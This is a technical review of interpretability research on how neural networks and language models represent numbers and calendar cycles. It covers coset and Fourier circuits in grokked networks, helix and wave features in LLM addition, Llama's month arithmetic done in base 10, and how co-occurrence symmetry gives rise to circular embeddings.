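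Dashiell Stander and co-authors studied the same permutation tasks in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and reached a different conclusion. A subgroup is a smaller group inside a larger one, such as the 24 reorderings that leave the fifth object in place. Combining every member of a subgroup with one fixed element gives a coset. In this example, putting the fixed element on one side gives five cosets of 24 reorderings each, sorted by where the fifth object ends up. A network can use coset membership to find the answer without multiplying matrices. If b moves the fifth object to second place, and a moves whatever is in second place to third, then doing b and then a moves the fifth object to third place. A few such facts are enough to identify the whole reordering. According to McCracken and colleagues, Stander's networks were trained under the same conditions as Chughtai's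 but used circuits based on cosets, which refutes the claim that the matrix algorithm is universal.

The ablations by Chughtai and colleagues can't distinguish between the two accounts. The 25 yes-or-no facts of the form "this reordering moves object i to place j", each of which defines a coset, span the same space as a constant and the 16 entries of the standard matrices. Removing the standard representation therefore also removes the information about these cosets. A more direct sign of matrix multiplication would be the presence of ρ(ab), the matrix for the combined reordering, in the neurons' activity, but it accounted for only 11% of the variance in the neurons associated with the standard representation. Deleting that part ruined performance, so the network needed it, but a coset circuit would also need information about the combined reordering.

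### One abstract algorithm?

McCracken and colleagues tried to reconcile these findings using a looser description, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The ordinary theorem identifies a number from its remainders. If a number between 0 and 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the possibilities to one coset, and the two cosets share only one number in that range.

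A prime number has no smaller factors that give such remainders, but a wave can select numbers in a similar, less exact way. With p = 7 and k = 2, the numbers appear around the circle in the order 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3. A neuron that responds most strongly to 1 therefore also responds to 4 and 5, the numbers on either side of it. McCracken and colleagues call a run of neighbours like this an approximate coset. Another frequency puts the numbers in a different order and groups 1 with different neighbours, so combining a few frequencies singles out the answer.

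They proved that the number of frequencies needed to give the right answer a useful lead over the others grows only with the logarithm of p. By their formula, four frequencies chosen at random for p = 113 give a lead of more than 0.4 at least half the time. For a million possible answers, 12 frequencies are enough for a lead of more than 1.2. In experiments with networks that had trainable embeddings, the number of frequencies also grew roughly logarithmically. When the modulus was 66, which has exact cosets, the networks tended to use frequencies that matched the cosets more often than others, but neurons with either kind of frequency behaved alike.

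The description covers Clock, Pizza and coset circuits because it leaves open how a network carries out each step. This also makes it hard to refute, although it does predict a logarithmic count. For permutations it relies on Stander's results, and McCracken and colleagues did not test groups between the two extremes of modular addition and permutations. They conjecture that the description applies to all groups. Even for modular addition, they found that a network can occasionally succeed with a single frequency.

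### Less symmetric rules

Replacing addition with another polynomial modulo p can weaken the symmetry. In a² + b², for example, raising a by 1 changes the answer by 2a + 1, which depends on a. But a network can still compute this rule by squaring each input and then adding the results modulo p. Gromov showed that his exact weights work for any rule of the form f(a) + g(b) if the input waves use f(a) and g(b) in place of a and b, even when f and g are random relabellings. The same mechanism can therefore work on tasks with no visible shift symmetry.

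Multiplication is also related to addition. The successive powers of 3, modulo 7, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, so every nonzero number is a power of 3, and multiplying two of them adds their exponents modulo 6. For example, 2 × 6 is 3² × 3³ = 3⁵, which is 5. Zero is not a power of 3 and needs separate treatment. Gromov's networks learned multiplication, but he had no formula for the weights.

In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) examined transformers trained on these and other rules with p = 97. Networks that learned subtraction used a few frequencies in their embeddings, as with addition, but treated the two inputs asymmetrically in later layers. Networks that learned multiplication used all the frequencies in roughly equal amounts, with cosines much stronger than sines.

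The apparent loss of structure may only reflect a different labelling. Suppose a network arranges the nonzero numbers on a circle in order of their exponents. A classical result about Gauss sums, which are sums of products of the two kinds of wave, implies that such a circle contains every ordinary nonzero frequency with equal strength. Each such circle also consists entirely of cosines or entirely of sines. Circles of exponents would therefore produce the pattern that Furuta and colleagues observed, although the pattern alone doesn't prove that the networks used them.

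Their transfer experiments fit this explanation. They froze parts of a trained network and trained the rest on another task. Frozen embeddings from addition hindered learning multiplication, and vice versa, even with 90% of the data. But when they froze the layers between the embedding and the output and let new embeddings form, addition and multiplication each sped up learning of the other. This would be expected if multiplication needs new labels but combines them in the same way. However, the experiment is an imperfect test of similarity, because frozen layers from subtraction made it hard to learn even subtraction again.

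The results for several polynomials suggest that relabelling matters more than the visible symmetry of the table:

| Rule modulo p | Equivalent form | Result |
|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | Addition of squares | Gromov's exact weights reach 100% |
| ab + b | (a + 1) × b | Furuta and colleagues found patterns from both addition and multiplication |
| a² + ab + b² | No separate relabelling known | Gromov reports about 97% accuracy, and 100% only with over 95% of the data |
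| a³ + ab² + b | No separate relabelling known | Gromov reports at most 1%, even with 90% of the data |

The third rule has plenty of symmetry. Modulo 97, it equals (a − 35b)(a − 61b), a product of two quantities that each mix both inputs. A network that receives a and b as separate labels can't produce these quantities by relabelling each input on its own. The amount of symmetry in a rule is therefore a poor guide to whether the Fourier mechanism will appear, because it also matters whether the symmetry acts on each input separately.

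Furuta and colleagues found that networks trained on polynomials that factor into simpler expressions often combine the wave patterns of addition and multiplication. They found no clear pattern for harder polynomials that don't factor this way, but the networks failed to learn most of these, so there was usually no successful calculation to analyse. The experiments don't show how a network would compute a learnable rule that no relabelling turns into a group operation.

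## Addition and calendar questions in large language models

Large language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, where addition modulo a prime is rare. Ordinary addition doesn't wrap around, but calendar arithmetic does, since five months after November is April. That makes calendar questions the closest everyday counterpart to modular addition. Researchers who looked inside models doing both kinds of problem found circles and waves like those in the small networks, but the best-studied model doesn't use the calendar's own circle to add.

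### Waves without wraparound

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, studied GPT-2-XL, a model with about 1.5 billion weights. They trained it further on sums of two numbers up to 260, after which it answered 99.7% of unseen sums correctly. They measured how much each layer raised or lowered the score of each possible answer. For 15 + 93, some layers raised the scores of all numbers near 108. Others raised the scores of every second or every tenth number, including 108. The strongest short-period waves in these scores had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. All of these repeat every ten numbers, so they carry information only about the last digit.

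Zhou and colleagues tested whether the model needs both long and short waves by filtering each kind out of the layers' outputs. Accuracy fell to 5.9% without the long waves and to 27.1% without the short ones. They also filtered the attention and neuron parts of each layer separately. When the neurons' output lacked long waves, the answers were off by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100 but still had the right last digit. When the attention output lacked short waves, the answers were off by less than 6.

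The waves came from the earlier training on text. GPT-2-XL trained on the same sums from random weights reached 94.4% accuracy but developed no short waves, and it was often wrong by one. GPT-2-small reached only 54% from random weights, but 100% when it started with the number embeddings of a pretrained model, which already contain the waves. In the toy networks, though, the modular addition table was enough to produce waves. This is the problem Liu described, in which a toy network and a real one show the same behaviour for different reasons. But other training settings might have produced waves from the sums alone.

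### Numbers on a helix

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports a similar pattern in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, three models with 6 to 8 billion weights and no extra training on sums. It describes the internal state for each number from 0 to 99 as a position on a line combined with positions on four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line and one circle make a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole shape a generalised helix. The line is necessary because all four periods divide 100, so the circles alone can't distinguish 8 from 108.

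The researchers tested the helix by activation patching, which means replacing part of the model's internal state during a calculation. While GPT-J worked on a sum, they replaced its state for the first number with the helix position of a different number. This raised the score of the new correct answer by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the different number's complete state and 3.09 for a polynomial description with as many terms as the helix. The helix worked less well for some other tasks, including multiplication and division, so the models probably also represent numbers in other ways.

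In GPT-J, attention in layers 9 to 14 copies most of the information about the two numbers to the end of the question. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 then compute the sum's position on a helix, and later layers turn that position into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the model uses the Clock algorithm. But they couldn't isolate the step that multiplies sines and cosines, and the Pizza algorithm also produces the sum's position on a circle, so their experiments are better evidence for addition on circles than for the Clock in particular. The helix for the sum also had a weaker effect in Llama-3.1-8B, and they suspect that this model uses additional methods.

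Circles may help even without wraparound because they reduce the effect of noise. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's internal states for numbers, and the fit looked almost perfect (R² = 0.997). Yet adding positions along that line gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums below 100, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself. Neighbouring numbers are so close together on the line that small errors can change the answer. Circles with short periods move these numbers further apart, much as extra frequencies in modular addition widen the gap between the right answer and the others.

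Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, describe the circles slightly differently. In Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, they found a separate circle for each decimal digit. The circle for the last digit is the same as the period-10 circle of the helix. The circle for the tens digit resembles the period-100 circle, but the position on it changes only once every ten numbers.

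### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) reached a different conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They argue that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models have no single algorithm for arithmetic and instead combine many simple rules, which they call a bag of heuristics. For instance, one neuron in Llama 3 8B responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range, so it slightly raises the score of 158 when the question is 226 − 68. Other neurons respond when the first number is even or when one of the numbers falls in a certain range.

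Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons in each of the last 16 layers are enough for most of Llama 3 8B's arithmetic. An automatic procedure matched 91% of these neurons to at least one rule. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time, accuracy on sums to which the rule applied fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, more than on other sums. The remaining accuracy fits their account, because several other rules apply to each sum.

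They also examined Pythia-6.9B at points between 23,000 and 143,000 training steps. The rules accumulated gradually, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier method. At every point, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero.

This is good evidence that the neurons matter and that each responds to a limited pattern, but weaker evidence that the rules are unrelated. Nikankin and colleagues chose the types of rule by looking at the neurons' responses, and an organised method based on waves would also produce neurons that respond to even numbers or to a range of results.

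### Circles of weekdays and months

Language models also arrange weekdays and months in circles, in calendar order. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, 2024) found these circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by automatically searching for features that need more than one dimension. They then asked models questions such as "Two days from Monday is".

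| Model | Weekday questions correct | Month questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

GPT-2 has the circles but answers the calendar questions no better than chance, so the presence of a circle doesn't show that a model can calculate with it. In Mistral and Llama, Engels and colleagues moved the state for the starting day or month to a different point on its circle and replaced everything else in that state with an average. In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost as strongly as replacing the whole state with the one for the new day or month. The models therefore use the circle to identify the starting point, but the experiment doesn't show whether they then add by rotating around it.

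Later work suggests that the weekday circle doesn't behave like a continuous dial. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved an early-layer state of Llama-3.1-8B around the circle in equal steps. The model's output changed little near each weekday and quickly in between. Engels and colleagues had reported that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues found similar shifts for clock times, but these were at most about 6°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts about as large. But modular addition on weekdays needs only seven separate positions, so these results don't rule out rotation from one weekday to another.

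### How Llama finds five months after November

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested whether Llama-3.1-8B answers calendar questions by rotating around these circles. Their questions involved moving forward by up to two full cycles through the months, the weekdays or the hours of a 24-hour clock. They also gave the model ordinary sums of numbers up to 100.

Llama answered every month question correctly when the answer fell in the same calendar year, but only 55% when it fell after December. This was a first clue that the model might not be adding months on a circle, where four months after November should be no harder than four months after January. Llama also did poorly on explicit questions of the form "(a + b) mod 12".

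According to Feucht and colleagues, the model converts the month to a number, adds in base 10 and then converts the total back to a month. For "What month is five months after November?", the steps would be:

1. **Represent the month.** At the word "November", the internal state has a position on the circle of months.
2. **Gather the inputs.** Attention copies first "five" and then "November" to the end of the question. Both are there by layer 18 of the model's 32 layers.
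3. **Add.** Neurons in layer 18 add 5 and 11 to get 16.
4. **Convert the total.** Later layers turn 16 into April. A circle of months becomes detectable at the end of the question only around layers 22 to 25.

Feucht and colleagues located where the model does the addition by searching for small parts of its internal state that hold the starting month, the number of months to add and the answer. They copied these parts from one question to another. For example, copying the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer to December. Just before the neurons in layer 18, copying the starting month produced the predicted answer in 93% of tests, and copying the number of months did so in 97.5%. Just after these neurons, they could no longer reliably change the starting month on its own, but copying the answer worked in 85% of tests. The neurons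 in layer 18 therefore combine the two inputs.

Researchers tested whether Llama's internal result for a month question was a month or a number by copying results between different kinds of question. When they copied the result for "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, Llama tended to answer 14, which is 6 + 8. In more than 60% of such tests, Llama gave either the expected total or a number exactly 100 higher, such as 114. The copied result never made Llama more likely to name a month. In the other direction, copying the result of 6 + 8 into a month question should produce February. This worked about as often as Llama normally answers month questions correctly.

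The distinction between 3 and 15 is the strongest evidence against a 12-step rotation. Both totals correspond to March, so they would be the same point on a circle of months, but Llama gave different numbers when Feucht and colleagues copied them into sums. For month questions that Llama answered incorrectly, such as twenty months after October, copying revealed the correct total in 63% of tests. In those cases, the error occurred in converting the total to a month.

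The model represents totals as waves. Feucht and colleagues used ordinary sums to find directions in the internal state along which values vary with the total, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. They then adjusted these waves during calendar questions to represent a different total. On average, the answers changed as predicted, but only when the researchers made the waves ten times their normal size, and even then the adjustment failed on some questions. The waves influence the answer, but the later layers probably also use other information.

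Only 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in layer 18, account for most of the layer's contribution to these tasks. Feucht and colleagues tested them by switching them off and, separately, by switching off all the other neurons in the layer.

| Task | Normal accuracy | 28 neurons off | All others in layer 18 off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums up to 100 + 100 | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% |
| Months, up to 12 ahead | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% |
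| Weekdays, up to 7 ahead | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% |
| Hours, up to 24 ahead | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% |

The neurons form clusters, each with its own period. For example, four hours after 18:00 gives a total of 22, which the period-5 neurons together represent as position 2 on a five-step circle and the period-10 neurons as position 2 on a ten-step circle. Two other neurons distinguish even totals from odd ones. Switching off only those two makes Llama give more probability to the months on either side of the correct one.

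Each neuron in Llama multiplies two values computed from the model's internal state. In 17 of the 28 neurons, one value depends mainly on the starting hour and the other mainly on the number of hours to add. These neurons could perform the multiplication needed to add angles, although Feucht and colleagues didn't show that they follow the trigonometric identities exactly.

The evidence is less clear for weekdays because how the model numbers them is uncertain. The copying experiments worked best with Monday as 5, but the wave experiments worked best with Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. The study also covers only one model and only questions that count forwards. It doesn't explain how the later layers turn 16 into April.

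These findings are compatible with the interventions of Engels and colleagues, who changed the model's representation of the month at the word for that month, before the addition. The circle can supply the starting month even if the model does the addition elsewhere.

### Comparing the accounts on one sum

The differences are easier to see when each account is applied to 15 + 93 = 108:

| Account | Main model | How the model would reach 108 |
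|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | GPT-2-XL, trained further on sums | Long waves favour numbers near 108, and short waves favour numbers ending in 8 |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J | On the ten-step circle, positions 5 and 3 combine to give 8. The other circles work in the same way, and the line distinguishes 108 from 8 |
| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | One neuron might respond to a first number ending in 5 and another to totals between 100 and 120, and each adds to the score of 108 |
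| Feucht and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Separate clusters of neurons find that the total is even, leaves remainder 3 when divided by 5, and ends in 8 |

Much of the apparent conflict comes from different descriptions of the same kind of neuron. A neuron that responds to totals ending in 8 is a heuristic in one account and part of a period-10 wave in another. The real disagreement is whether such neurons work together as one method. In layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B they appear to, since they form clusters that jointly indicate the right total. But Feucht and colleagues reduced only this layer to 28 neurons and left the others intact, and Nikankin and colleagues found important neurons in 16 layers. The later layers may still use many separate rules to turn the total into an answer.

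The findings also differ on where the model calculates the last digit. Zhou and colleagues attribute it mainly to attention, while Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute the addition mainly to neurons. Both could be partly right. In GPT-J, earlier neurons calculate a sum, and some late attention components pass it on to the answer. If GPT-2-XL does the same, its attention output would contain short waves even though neurons had done the addition.

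How a model adds also depends on how it reads and writes numbers. GPT-J and the Llama models treat a number such as 108 as a single unit, but some models process one digit at a time and need additional steps to combine the digits. These models also have to handle carrying. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) reports that several models look only one digit ahead for carries when they add more than two numbers. In *Shattered Compositionality* (Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues, 2026), small transformers that wrote sums of four numbers digit by digit learned the highest digit first and the last digit last. A person working by hand would start with the last digit because carries move upwards. These networks were trained only on sums, so patterns in text can't explain their behaviour.

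### Why base 10 favours particular periods

In modular addition with a prime p, relabelling the numbers can turn any frequency into any other, so chance determines which frequencies a network uses. Numbers in text are not interchangeable in this way, because people write them in base 10 and often round them to multiples of 5 or 10. The last digit repeats every ten numbers and the last two digits every hundred, so waves with matching periods are likely to help a model predict text. This probably explains why periods of 2, 5 and 10 recur in models from different developers instead of varying by chance.

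Ten is not prime, so Llama can use exact cosets, such as the even numbers, whereas a network trained on a prime modulus has only approximate ones.

A period of 12 would let a model add months without converting the total. But text also involves adding many other things, such as prices, ages and dates, so a model that has learned base-10 addition can reuse it for months and learn only the conversion. A small network trained only on addition modulo 12 has no such method to reuse.

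Of the findings from modular addition, the circular representation of numbers has the strongest support in language models. The mechanism carried over only in part, and the particular frequencies did not carry over. Llama combines its inputs separately for each period, as the small networks do for each frequency, but it doesn't use the period of the calendar. Its circle of months therefore doesn't imply that it adds with the rest of the modular algorithm. The models whose internals researchers examined here date from 2024 or earlier and have at most 70 billion weights, so the strongest current models may work differently.

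## Circular representations when the symmetry of text is imperfect

Llama adds months in base 10, so modular arithmetic is probably not the reason it arranges them in a circle. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces the circle to a symmetry in text. How often two months appear near each other depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year. This symmetry is only approximate. The researchers also tested what happens when they remove the part of the statistics that shows it most directly.

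### From word counts to circles

A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word. Programs such as word2vec learn embeddings from how often pairs of words appear near each other. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability of finding words i and j together, and let Pᵢ and Pⱼ be their separate probabilities. Karkada and colleagues use the normalised co-occurrence

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

This quantity is zero if the words appear together exactly as often as chance predicts, and 2/3 if they appear together twice that often. It always lies between −2 and 2.

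Earlier work had shown that word2vec approximately factorises this matrix. Training adjusts the embeddings until the dot product of any two is close to the M value for those words. An eigenvector of M is a list of values, one per word, that multiplying by M only rescales. If each embedding has d numbers, the best fit uses the d leading eigenvectors, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. The first gives the first coordinate of every word, the second gives the second coordinate, and so on.

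Now suppose that M for two months depends only on the interval between them, so that January and March have the same value as November and January. Each row of the month matrix is then the row above it shifted by one place. Mathematicians call such a matrix circulant, and its eigenvectors are sines and cosines. To see why, multiply the matrix by the wave cos(wx), where x is the month. The result at each month is a weighted sum of the wave's values at all the months. The months r places before and after have equal weights, and

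cos(w(x + r)) + cos(w(x − r)) = 2cos(wr) × cos(wx)

Every such pair therefore contributes a multiple of the original wave. The same identity holds for the sine, with the same multiple, so the sine and cosine of each frequency have equal eigenvalues.

Four seasons are enough to show how this produces a circle. Let M be 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons and 0.2 for opposite ones. The first row of the matrix is then 1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.5, and the eigenvectors are:

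| Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.8 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.2 |

The first eigenvector gives every season the same value, so subtracting the average embedding removes it. The two eigenvectors with equal eigenvalues put spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1). After scaling, these points lie on a circle of radius 0.63. The last eigenvector raises two opposite seasons by 0.22 and lowers the other two by the same amount, which bends the circle into a saddle. Researchers have found the same shape, which they compare to a Pringle, for the months in language models.

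The circular arrangement doesn't require exact symmetry. If the spring–autumn value were 0.3 instead of 0.2, the pair of eigenvalues would become 0.7 and 0.8. The circle would become an ellipse about 6% narrower in one direction, with the seasons still in order.

### Predictions for months, years and states

Unlike modular addition with a prime modulus, text favours particular frequencies. Karkada and colleagues found that co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially as the interval between months grows. For a rate of decline set by σ, the wave with n cycles per year has an amplitude proportional to

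√(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²))

The amplitude falls as n rises, so the once-a-year wave is the largest and produces the circle. The twice-a-year wave is at least half as large and produces the saddle.

The researchers estimated σ from word counts in 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia, using a vocabulary of 25,000 words. They compared the predicted shapes with embeddings calculated from the same text and with the internal states of Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model with about two billion weights. The embeddings and internal states for the months of the year both resembled the predicted circle. When the researchers treated dates such as "January 1" as single words, the embeddings of all 365 dates also followed the predicted curves.

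Years don't wrap around, so the matrix for 1700 to 2020 isn't circulant. Its eigenvectors are still close to waves, but the ends of the range change their frequencies, and the years form an open, rippled curve. The embeddings matched this prediction except for kinks around the two world wars, which appear because Wikipedia has unusually many articles about those years, and this breaks the symmetry locally. In Gemma 2 2B, the states for 1735, 1835 and 1935 are more alike than the theory predicts because the model reads a year one digit at a time.

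American states are unevenly spaced in two dimensions, so there is no exact formula for their eigenvectors. Karkada and colleagues assumed that co-occurrence falls exponentially with distance and calculated the eigenvectors numerically for the 48 contiguous states. The leading ones vary slowly across the map, for example from one coast to the other. They found similar patterns in word embeddings, in Gemma 2 2B and in EmbeddingGemma, a model that converts whole passages into vectors. This test is looser than the one for months because they chose the two constants in the distance formula by eye. They also left out Gemma 2 2B's leading pattern, which mainly separated states with two-part names, such as West Virginia, from the others.

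The theory also explains the earlier finding that a linear formula can recover dates and locations from a model's internal state. The sum of a few slow waves can approximate a straight line, and the remaining error comes from the faster waves left out. For many words evenly spaced on a circle, the best linear formula using the R slowest waves has a squared error of at most 6/(π²R) of the coordinate's variance. With six waves, this bound is about 10%. In Wikipedia embeddings for 1900 to 2020, the error fell at about the predicted rate as the researchers included more waves.

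Some of the theory's simplifying assumptions are false for real text. The simplest version assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues, but the Wikipedia matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. Karkada and colleagues give a more general version that allows negative eigenvalues, but it is harder to apply. Their simpler predictions usually get the overall size of the shapes wrong, but the frequencies and relative amplitudes are about right.

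### Measuring the imperfection

Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, measured how symmetric the month statistics are. They used text8, a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia, and replaced the value for each pair of months with the average for all pairs the same interval apart. These averages accounted for 87% of the variation in the original values. The remaining 13% distorted the circle only slightly. Neighbouring months were typically 31° apart, where perfect symmetry would give 30°. The average cosine similarity between the predicted and actual positions was 0.96, compared with 0.35 when the researchers shuffled the months.

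Storan and colleagues also extended the theory to other symmetries. In 371 chorales by Bach, they counted how often pairs of the 24 major and minor chords appeared close together. Shifting all the chords by the same number of semitones, or turning them upside down, leaves these counts roughly unchanged. This symmetry accounted for 82% of the variation, and the chords' positions matched the prediction with a similarity of 0.98. These positions form the circle of fifths, a standard diagram in music theory.

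The researchers calculated the month and chord embeddings directly from the co-occurrence matrix. The close matches show that approximate symmetry is enough to produce the predicted shape, but they don't show whether a neural network would learn it. More direct evidence comes from ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences, whose internal states matched the predicted pattern with a similarity of 0.91.

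The symmetry depends on the text as well as the subject. Language models can represent stars and constellations by their positions on the celestial sphere. With a corresponding symmetry in the text, co-occurrence would depend only on the angle between two objects. In text8, Storan and colleagues found almost no correlation between co-occurrence and this angle (0.01), partly because the names of many stars and constellations have other meanings. Four astronomy books totaling only 131,000 words had correlations of 0.22 to 0.45. The researchers selected these four from 24 books because they passed a test for this correlation, so the four books show that such text exists but not that it is common. Storan and colleagues acknowledge that many families of words will have no such symmetry.

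### Removing the month–month co-occurrences

Karkada and colleagues then removed the direct evidence that the months form a cycle. In the full Wikipedia matrix, they set M to zero for every pair of months, as if months appeared together only by chance. They left the values linking months to other words unchanged and calculated new embeddings with 1,000 dimensions.

The months still formed a circle in the right order. The dot products of their embeddings closely matched the month–month values that the researchers had removed. The rest of the vocabulary must therefore contain enough information to reconstruct those values.

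Karkada and colleagues attribute this to words that are more common at certain times of year. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. They model this with a hidden variable t, the time of year. Each word i has a favourite time tᵢ, and its probability rises and falls around that time:

P(i | t) = P(i) × (1 + g(t − tᵢ))

where g is largest at zero and averages zero over the year. If words appear independently once t is fixed, averaging over the year gives

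P(i, j) = P(i) × P(j) × (1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ))

where K depends only on the interval between the two words' favourite times. The matrix for all seasonal words is therefore circulant if these times are evenly spaced, and the months are only a small part of it.

The four seasons show why the removal has so little effect. Suppose each season has ten other words that behave exactly like its name, so the matrix has 44 rows. The two equal eigenvalues are then 8.8 instead of 0.8. Setting all 16 values among the season names to zero lowers these eigenvalues only to 8.73. In embeddings made from the three leading eigenvectors, the names still lie on a circle, with 92% of the original radius.

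In general, the eigenvalues and the gaps between them grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the removal always changes the same 144 values. A standard theorem limits how far a change to a matrix can turn its eigenvectors, and the limit is proportional to the size of the change divided by the gap, so doubling the number of seasonal words halves that limit. The number of dimensions also matters because, in the simplest version of the theory, embeddings with as many dimensions as words would reproduce every value in the matrix, including the new zeros, and the circle would disappear. Embeddings with fewer dimensions keep only the strongest patterns, which many words share.

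Real words also differ in ways unrelated to season, such as gender or number. Karkada and colleagues extended the model to include such yes-or-no properties. They proved that the seasonal waves occupy their own eigenvectors if season and the other properties affect co-occurrence independently.

The researchers also tested the explanation on much smaller sets of words. They combined the 12 months with 10 strongly seasonal words, again setting the month–month values to zero, and recovered the correct order. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words "one" to "seventeen", the order was wrong, which shows that the additional words must carry seasonal information. With 100 seasonal words the reconstruction was very good, and the error fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of words used. The researchers had chosen these 100 words by how strongly their association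 with the months followed a yearly wave, so the result shows that seasonal words can support the reconstruction, but not how common such words are. The test on the full vocabulary doesn't depend on any such choice.

An earlier experiment on analogies had a similar result. Word embeddings could still complete analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to queen" after researchers deleted every sentence that contained both words of a pair.

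Removing the month–month values is like adding an irrelevant perturbation in physics, whose relative effect shrinks at larger scales. Here, the relative effect shrinks as the number of words grows. But this argument covers only changes to a fixed number of values. If Wikipedia's editors wrote about summer differently from winter throughout the vocabulary, the change would grow along with the gaps, and adding more words wouldn't reduce its effect. The experiment also leaves the seasonal pattern of the other words intact. It shows that the circle doesn't depend on the months' co-occurrences with one another, but not that the circle would survive if the whole vocabulary lost its yearly symmetry.

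### The exception of "May"

"May" is also a common verb, so its co-occurrences reflect much more than the time of year, and its embedding lies away from the month circle. Karkada and colleagues left the word out when they calculated the circle's main directions in their word embeddings, both in the original comparison and in the removal test on the full vocabulary. Storan and colleagues instead tried to count only the uses of "may" that refer to the month.

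A language model can use context to correct the distortion. When Karkada and colleagues gave a model the word "May" alone, the word's position remained distorted in every layer. When they used the prompt "The month of the year is May", the distortion faded from layer to layer. A theory based on word pairs can't explain this, because it gives each word a single position regardless of context.

### A theorem about predicting the next word

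Language models learn by predicting the next word, so the proofs for word embeddings don't apply to them directly. *Uncovering Symmetry Transfer in Large Language Models via Layer-Peeled Optimization* (Du, He and Su, 2026) proves a related result for next-word prediction in a simplified model that keeps only the last layer. The model has one vector for each context and one for each possible next word, and their dot product is the word's score in that context. Training can choose any vectors within a limit on their total size, which stands in for the usual penalty on large weights.

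In one of their examples, the context is "A project starts on Monday and finishes on", and the next word is Tuesday with probability 0.5, Wednesday with 0.3 and Thursday with 0.2. If the project starts on Tuesday instead, each probability moves forward by one day. When this holds for all seven starting days, the best vectors have the same symmetry. The proof has four main steps:

1. The prediction error depends only on the table of scores, with one row for each possible next word and one column for each context. Adding the same number to all the scores for a context changes nothing, so the scores in each column can be made to average zero.
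2. Finding the best table is then a convex problem with exactly one solution.
3. Moving every day forward by one, in both the contexts and the answers, leaves the problem unchanged. The shifted table is therefore also a solution, so it must be the same table. This makes the table circulant.
4. The table determines the dot products between the word vectors and those between the context vectors. These dot products therefore form circulant matrices too.

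The theorem assumes that the best solution uses the full size allowance and that the vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are candidate words. The days of the week easily meet the second condition, since there are only seven of them and language models use thousands of dimensions.

A different symmetry gives a different shape. If the candidate words are completely interchangeable, the best word vectors all have the same length, and the angle between every pair is the same. Their matrix of dot products is also circulant, even though the words have no order. A circulant matrix for the weekdays is therefore consistent with a circle but doesn't prove that the vectors form one.

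Du and colleagues looked for these patterns in seven models with public weights, from GPT2-XL to GPT-OSS-120B. For weekdays, they measured how far the matrix of dot products between the models' output vectors was from the nearest circulant matrix, and did the same for the final internal states produced by prompts such as "Today is Monday. Tomorrow is". They report that the models approximately follow the predicted symmetry. However, unlike Storan and colleagues, they don't compare these distances with those for shuffled labels, so it is hard to judge how much of the agreement comes from the order of the days. Their theorem requires exact symmetry, and they describe the effect of approximate symmetry as an open problem.

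### How far the explanation extends to language models

The explanation is well supported for word embeddings, where researchers have proofs and can change the statistics to test their effect. The evidence for large language models is weaker because it consists of matches between predicted and observed shapes. Neither Karkada and colleagues nor Du and colleagues trained a language model on altered text to see whether its circle changed. Another process could produce a similar circle, although a coincidence is unlikely because the theory succeeds with months, years and states.

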